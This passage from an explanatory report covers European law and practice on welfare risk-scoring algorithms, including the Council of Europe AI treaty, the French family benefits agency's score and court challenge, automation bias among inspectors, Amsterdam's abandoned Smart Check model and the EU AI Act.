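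The treaty's provision on explanation is close to the Declaration's but sets a higher threshold. People must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system has made or "substantially informed", whereas the Declaration requires only that the system informed the decision. The word "substantially" could matter in welfare cases, because an authority might argue that a risk score merely flagged a case for review and that the official's own findings decided it. The treaty also gives people a way to complain to the competent authorities. However, it does not promise a decision made without automation or require governments to publish their assessments, as the 2020 guidelines recommend. It is written for public services in general, and none of its articles deals with destitution or with continuing benefits during a dispute.

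The treaty also covers less software. The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Steering Committee for Human Rights' guide for officials, says the treaty's definition of AI leaves out simpler programs that only execute rules written by people. CAHAI's feasibility study had included such rule-based systems. Under the final definition, the Dutch risk model would count as AI, while SyRI is harder to place because the court never established how its model worked. The Universal Credit calculation would not count, so the two older, non-binding texts serve a claimant like Danielle Johnson better.

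### Signatures and ratifications

In late October 2026 the Framework Convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The signatories are 15 Council of Europe members, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so the treaty needs four more ratifications, including three by members.

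The United Kingdom has signed the treaty but not ratified it. Neither the Netherlands nor any other EU country is on the list, because the EU joined as a bloc. The European Commission intends to carry out the treaty within the EU only through the AI Act and other existing EU law. So even after the treaty enters into force, a Dutch benefits office would look to EU law for its duties, and the treaty would probably change little in its daily work.

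### HUDERIA

The treaty requires risk assessments but lets parties choose the method. One option is HUDERIA, a non-binding method that the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) adopted in November 2024. The CAI also negotiated the treaty. The name HUDERIA combines "human rights", "democracy", "rule of law" and "impact assessment".

The method has four parts. An authority begins with a context-based risk analysis of the system's purpose, where it will operate and whom it could affect, and uses this to decide how much further scrutiny the system needs. It consults the people likely to be affected. It then assesses how serious and likely each possible harm is, how many people it would reach and whether it could be reversed. Finally, it plans how to prevent or reduce the harms and provide remedies. It repeats the work when the system or its setting changes.

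For a benefits office, reversibility is probably the most useful of these criteria. The same wrong score may lead to a late payment of 20 euros or to an eviction, but the office can undo only the late payment. An assessor who took this seriously would reach the Declaration's argument about destitution without having read it. But HUDERIA is a method for examining systems, so a family facing eviction cannot use it to make the office continue a payment.

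### The 2026 Recommendation on equality

On 4 March 2026 the deputies adopted the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1* (2026), on equality and AI. It covers public and private AI systems. Like the earlier recommendations, it is not binding, though the ministers ask governments to report back on what they have done. According to the Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence*, the steering committee responsible for anti-discrimination plans to collect promising national practices by 2027.

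This recommendation gives claimants much more than the Declaration does, provided their complaint is about discrimination. Its list of protected characteristics includes nationality and migrant status, which the 2021 Declaration left out. It also warns of discrimination by proxy, where a seemingly neutral fact such as an address stands in for a protected characteristic. It says states should require impact assessments before a system goes into use, and should maintain or at least consider public registers of AI systems that significantly affect human rights. States should also make human oversight and appeals available.

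The most valuable provisions concern proof and speed. A claimant who suspects discrimination usually cannot see the model or the data, so the ministers suggest rules that would shift the burden of proof, notably where an authority took no steps against bias or refused to disclose information it had to provide. Under such rules, the Dutch tax administration could have been required to show that a parent's citizenship had not counted against her. The ministers also encourage fast procedures with interim decisions in urgent cases. A court could use an interim decision to keep a benefit in payment, which is the nearest any of these later texts comes to the Declaration's fourth point. But the procedure is for alleged victims of discrimination, so it would not cover a family ruined by a calculation that harms everyone equally.

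The ministers name social services, housing and welfare among the fields where measures may be necessary. The European Commission had pressed for a narrower list matching the high-risk areas in the AI Act, or for softer wording about the other fields. The final text keeps welfare in the main list, but governments need only monitor media, advertising, sport and culture, and address problems where appropriate, which looks like a concession to the Commission.

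When the EU's governments voted on a common position in November 2025, Bulgaria abstained because the draft recommendation used gender-related terms that it considered incompatible with its constitution. Its Constitutional Court had ruled that "sex" in the constitution has only a biological meaning, and Bulgaria declared that it would read the recommendation in that sense. Hungary made a similar reservation about the word "gender" and opposed the EU decision, partly because it did not accept that a non-binding recommendation could have legal effects in the EU. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025) contains both statements. The deputies' decision of March 2026, the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee on Anti-discrimination, Diversity and Inclusion (CDADI)* (2026), records the adoption without any national statements.

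### How the organisation has used the Declaration

The 2026 Recommendation refers to the Framework Convention but not to the Declaration, even where it deals with welfare. The Committee had mentioned the Declaration earlier, at the end of its June 2021 reply to the Parliamentary Assembly on AI and labour markets. According to the Council of Europe, the Committee had first sent the Assembly's request to PECS, CAHAI, the European Committee of Social Rights and another Charter committee for possible comments. PECS had handled the Declaration, so it may well have suggested the reference. Three weeks after the June reply, the Committee answered a second request from the Assembly, on the democratic governance of AI. That reply also concerns public bodies' use of AI but does not mention the Declaration.

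The Declaration remained part of the programme's social policy work. PECS's mandate had also required a study of digitalisation and social rights, and its successor, the European Committee for Social Cohesion (CCS), issued one in 2022. A Council of Europe brochure, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists the study next to the Declaration.

The most recent text to use the Declaration is the January 2026 Handbook, which has a chapter on social services and welfare. The Steering Committee for Human Rights lists the Declaration there as further reading, along with the Venice Commission's opinion, Alston's report on the digital welfare state and Amnesty International's study of the Dutch case. The committee bases its analysis on treaties and case law. This is reasonable in a guide for officials, who need to know what a court might hold against them.

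The European Court of Human Rights generally respects national choices on welfare unless they are "manifestly without reasonable foundation", especially when money is short. It is much stricter when a state treats people differently because of race, sex, nationality or disability, which requires "very weighty reasons". The Dutch citizenship indicator would have had to meet that stricter test, while the "all or nothing" recovery might have faced only the milder one. The Handbook also notes that the Court has sometimes shifted the burden of proof to the authorities when only they know the relevant facts, as will often be true of a secret risk model. Under the Social Charter, states must give people access to social security, assistance and welfare services without discrimination.

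The Council of Europe guide is more realistic about human oversight than the Declaration. It warns that staff may lack the time to question a system's recommendation or may defer to it, citing the Dutch officials who reviewed high-scoring files as an example. It is less careful about technology, since it calls the Universal Credit calculation an AI system although the guide's own definition would exclude it.

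The Handbook recognises that errors in welfare "can be fatal" for some of the most vulnerable people. But the welfare chapter does not advise an office to protect a family's income or home while it checks for a mistake. An official would find that concern only in the further reading.

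## Welfare algorithms in member states since 2021

European authorities have continued to score benefit claimants by risk since 2021. Two systems are unusually well documented in public: the French family benefits agency's score, which is in use and being challenged in court, and a model that Amsterdam built with great care and then abandoned. In both places, officials did much of what the Declaration's second point calls for, including testing for discrimination, but the burden of checks still fell unequally.

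### The French risk score

Each month the French family benefits agency (CNAF) pays about 13.8 million households and calculates a risk score for each. The score estimates how likely it is that a household has been overpaid by at least 600 euros over six months or more. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes the version in use since January 2026. Inspectors use a list of files ranked from highest to lowest score to choose whom to check, by asking for documents or by visiting. In 2024 they made 166,000 checks this way. These were under 1% of the agency's checks, most of which are automatic comparisons with other bodies' data, but they included nearly half of the on-site ones. Inspectors classed 7% of the 166,000 as fraud.

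The inputs are mostly the agency's own records on family, income, benefits and recent changes. The model is a logistic regression, in which each fact about a household multiplies the odds of an overpayment by a fixed number. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court filing by a digital rights group and other opponents of the score, lists many of these multipliers. In the part of the model that covers older periods, receiving more than 250 euros a month of the French in-work benefit multiplies the odds by 2.7. A household with an estimated risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 2.7 gives odds of 0.30, or a risk of 23%.

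This design avoids two faults of the Dutch childcare model. The agency estimated the multipliers from 12,000 files that it picked at random and checked, so the model was not based on officials' earlier ideas about whom to suspect. Bias could still enter through how inspectors judged those files. The agency also keeps the model fixed for several years, which prevents the model's own selections from becoming its training data.

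The agency left out gender, address, nationality, past checks and disputes. It kept other sensitive information only where the benefit rules could explain a link with overpayments. For example, it kept a child's age because some payments stop when children grow up or start earning. Disability benefits met this condition but were dropped for statistical reasons. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) lists disability benefits among the factors that raise a score, but this is not true of the 2026 version.

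The scores are still very uneven. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group of the agency's ethics committee, reports that about 31% of single-parent families have a large, lasting overpayment, against 18% of all households. These families account for 27% of such cases, which implies that they make up roughly 16% of households. Yet they made up 49% of the top 1% of scores under the previous model. Their higher rate of overpayment explains part of the gap, but ranking magnifies it, because a group with a somewhat higher average risk can dominate the very top of a list. The working group expected their share to fall to between 40% and 43% if inspectors checked the top 5% instead. This would spread the burden more evenly but require many more checks.

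Leaving out nationality did not produce equal results either. According to La Quadrature du Net, an internal study by the agency in October 2025 found that households with a non-EU national were over-represented in the top 5% of scores under the new model. Other facts in the file presumably stand in for nationality. The agency told the court that its own study was not reliable or significant enough to prove indirect discrimination, a position that is hard to defend because its statisticians had covered all claimants in 2024 rather than a sample.

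### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn the agency's refusal to stop using the score. La Quadrature du Net reports that ten more had joined them by January 2026, and that the French rights ombudsperson found serious discrimination in an opinion sent to the court in October 2025. The agency had earlier refused to disclose the source code in use, but published the new version's code on 15 January 2026. The organisations expected a public hearing in the spring. The court does not appear to have ruled since.

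French law bans discrimination on many grounds, including vulnerability caused by a person's economic situation. The organisations argue that the agency discriminates directly whenever a fact tied to a protected ground raises the score. The agency replies that most of the benefits prone to overpayment are means-tested, so a useful model cannot ignore income. It adds that the score selects households with no income less often than random checks would, because these households have little to declare wrongly. The organisations answer that using income to choose whom to investigate disadvantages people, whereas using it to calculate a benefit does not.

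The agency is probably right that income predicts errors, but this does not settle whether poor households should bear so many of the checks. The need for targeting may also be shrinking. Since March 2025 the agency has pre-filled claimants' income declarations nationwide with data from employers and social security bodies. A year later, claimants were approving 96% of them without asking for changes (CNAF, 2026). Fewer mistakes in the declarations should mean fewer overpayments to look for. The agency nevertheless plans to move some of the staff this frees to checks based on the score, though it is also lengthening the minimum gap between such checks on a household to 24 months.

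Neither the agency's description of the model nor the organisations' January filing cites the 2021 Declaration. The ethics minutes record that the Council of Europe has since 2017 urged authorities to abandon targeting models, but they do not name a text. The Declaration does not advise abandoning them. It calls for supervision and non-discrimination, and the agency can plausibly say it is working on both.

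### Human oversight and automation bias

Much of the legal argument in France depends on what the inspectors do with the list. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception allows a state to authorise such decisions by law, with safeguards. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

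The agency argues that the decision is whether to open a check, and that a human inspector makes it. La Quadrature du Net replies that the score largely determines the inspector's choice, and that if it did not, the agency could not show that it needed to score everybody. This reply overlooks a middle position, in which a ranking improves selection on average and inspectors still judge each file. But that position becomes harder to defend as inspectors follow the list more closely, and a list they often ignored would save them little work. The agency's own ethics working group saw a real risk that a court would treat the process as automated.

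An official who is free to depart from a score may still follow it. In *Protecting human rights in the digitalisation of social welfare systems*, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, Michael O'Flaherty (2026), describes automation bias as a human overseer's tendency to choose the machine's assessment over their own when the two conflict. Psychologists were studying the effect in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, although he calls the research recent.

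The French agency has some evidence on this from its previous model. Inspectors left 37% of the files with scores of 0.9 or more unchecked for twelve months, and the working group took this as a sign that decisions were not automatic. That inference is weak because inspectors could not normally repeat a score-based check on a household within 12 or 18 months, so some of the 37% may have been families they had recently checked. They also plan visits to save travel. According to CNAF, inspectors checked almost all of the top 1% of files. The two figures are compatible if many files score above 0.9 without reaching the top 1%, but the second suggests that inspectors follow the ranking for the files at the very top.

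Neither figure measures automation bias directly, since nobody recorded what the inspectors would have chosen without the list. An agency could measure it by giving two groups of inspectors the same files, sorted by score for one group and in random order for the other, and comparing their choices. The French agency plans only to track how many files remain unchecked at each level of score and for different groups of people.

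The usual reply is that training can make oversight effective. O'Flaherty wants overseers to learn that they are probably smarter than the tool and should watch it very closely, and the French agency is teaching inspectors about the model's possible biases. Giving inspectors the reasons for each score should also help. If they know that a file ranks high because of a child who is a student, they can ask whether the child has moved out. The agency told the court that its inspectors do not see the scores directly. Hiding the scores may make them less intimidating, but inspectors who see only a file's position on a list cannot check the reasoning behind it.

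Many Dutch authorities that answered a 2018 survey also stressed that an official always reviews or investigates an algorithm's result before a decision, according to *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), an overview of Dutch law on automated decisions. The Dutch benefits office could have given the same assurance about its childcare files, but the officials who reviewed them did not know why the algorithm had selected them.

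### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam is a good test of whether careful design is enough, because the city took most of the precautions that experts recommend. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to replace the first screening of welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model's code and results, which the city, unusually, agreed to share with journalists.

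Smart Check scored applications using 15 facts about the applicant and the application, none of them explicitly a protected characteristic such as gender or ethnic background. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them leading to rejection. Before using the model on anyone, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

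To test for bias, the city had to decide what fairness meant. For the original model, four common measures gave these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

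The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. Officials cannot generally equalise all four measures if the groups really differ in how many applications need investigating. For example, one group of 100 people might have 50 problem applications and another group of 100 might have 60. If a model finds half of the problems in each group and wrongly flags 14 people in each, it flags 39 people in the first group and 44 in the second, so the groups are unequal on the first measure. They are also unequal on the fourth, since 36% of the flags in the first group are wrong and 32% in the second.

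The city chose the second measure, to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly. By that measure, the original model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than those with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city then reweighted the past cases and retrained the model. It gave more weight to applications from people with a Western nationality that had deserved investigation and to applications from people with a non-Western nationality that had not, and less weight to the rest. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, although the model's existing bias against full-time parents grew.

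Amsterdam used the corrected model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. In the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it selected applications better than staff did. In live use, however, the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased but were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would end the project.

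The failure of the Smart Check pilot does not prove that a fair welfare model is impossible. The city had trained the model on past investigations, so more than half of its examples were suspicious applications, while staff normally flagged about 7% of people. This probably made the threshold too low. A random sample like the French one would have avoided this problem, but might not have removed the new bias, whose cause Lighthouse Reports could not establish. The journalists had only totals, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures.

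Amsterdam's experience shows that a correction that works on past applications can fail on new ones, even when competent people make it in good faith. The city protected applicants by measuring the system's performance during live use and being willing to stop it. The Declaration calls for neither, although the 2020 Recommendation on algorithms does call for regular assessments. But stopping also returned applicants to a human process that had wrongly investigated women more often than men.

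### Preventing errors and finding people who do not claim

The case for automation is stronger when the software is not used to accuse people. O'Flaherty welcomes digital welfare systems and says that in some places they already improve help for clients, routine office work and fraud detection. He also cites a 2025 study in which the OECD saw further uses in forecasting demand, identifying people in need and reaching those who do not claim the benefits they are due.

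The French agency uses its data to find households that may be missing out on benefits, notably the in-work benefit, and contacts them. A mistake does very little harm here, since a family that isn't entitled just receives a useless letter. Pre-filled declarations spare claimants a calculation that many got wrong. Checks of all kinds can also work in claimants' favour. In 2024, underpayments made up a quarter of the money the agency corrected.

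The risk score, however, targets only overpayments. CNAF defends this by estimating that about 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. This is a reasonable use of scarce inspectors if the aim is accurate spending, but a family short of money may care more about the uncorrected underpayments.

### What the law now requires

Amsterdam and the French agency adopted many of their safeguards voluntarily. The EU's AI Act of 2024 will make several of them compulsory. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Such systems need suitable data, records and human oversight, and the people overseeing them must be made aware of automation bias. A public body must also register such a system and assess its effects on fundamental rights before using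 it. People can ask for an explanation of the system's part in a decision that significantly affects them. This right resembles the Declaration's sixth point but is legally binding.

It is debatable whether these duties apply to a score that only selects files for checking. The Act exempts some tools that prepare a human decision, but not those that profile individuals, as the French score does. The French agency says its governance rules may cover AI later, which suggests that it does not regard the score as AI. But the Act's definition of AI, which Verboeket and van den Brink quote, covers systems that infer from their input how to generate predictions. It does not require them to keep learning, so a model fitted once to 12,000 files could well qualify.

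The timetable is a further weakness. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The 2024 text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless they significantly change those systems before then.

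The GDPR already applies, and national law adds to it. The Netherlands has no general law authorising algorithms in public administration, but authorities may normally use them at their discretion, within the limits of data protection and the principles of good administration. Dutch claimants challenge a particular decision in an administrative court, but must challenge the system itself in a civil court. Because claimants may not know whether the decision or the system was at fault, this division makes it harder to provide the access to remedies promised in the Declaration.

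The AI Act does not by itself bind the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Turkey, Ukraine, Switzerland and Serbia. However, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway apply the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, through their agreement with the EU, and the United Kingdom has kept its own version.

### The Commissioner's proposals

O'Flaherty gave his speech in Chișinău on 18 March 2026 and did not mention the Declaration, which the ministers had adopted five years and a day earlier. He named five risks. Authorities automate mainly for speed and efficiency, sometimes at the expense of quality. Systems can discriminate, and feedback loops can make the discrimination worse. The people overseeing the systems defer to them. Many people cannot use digital services, and he cited a 2023 finding by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency that only one in four people over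 65 has minimum digital skills. Governments also introduce these systems without telling people, who then cannot know what to challenge.

Discrimination, oversight and secrecy appear in the Declaration. Digital exclusion is the most important addition, because even a perfectly fair system is useless to someone who cannot log in. The Council of Europe's *Digitalisation of Social Protection Systems* (2026) reports that participants at the same event recommended that digital-by-default services never become digital only. They also asked for meaningful human review, accessible complaints procedures and regular impact assessments. But neither they nor the Commissioner took up the Declaration's fourth point, on protecting people from destitution while an authority carries out a decision.

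O'Flaherty urged EU governments to defend the AI Act against the simplification proposals, which he thought would weaken it if they all passed. He asked every state to ratify the Framework Convention and to test welfare algorithms with HUDERIA. He also wanted investment in digital skills and a central role for national human rights institutions and civil society groups, which often find the faults first. The French case supports the last point, because campaigners spent years asking for the code before the agency published the version in use.

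His advice on the treaty matters most outside the EU. He mentioned allegations about welfare systems in Serbia, France and Denmark. French and Danish claimants can expect some protection from the AI Act, even if it comes late. Serbian claimants would have similar protection only if Serbia ratified the Framework Convention or passed a comparable law.
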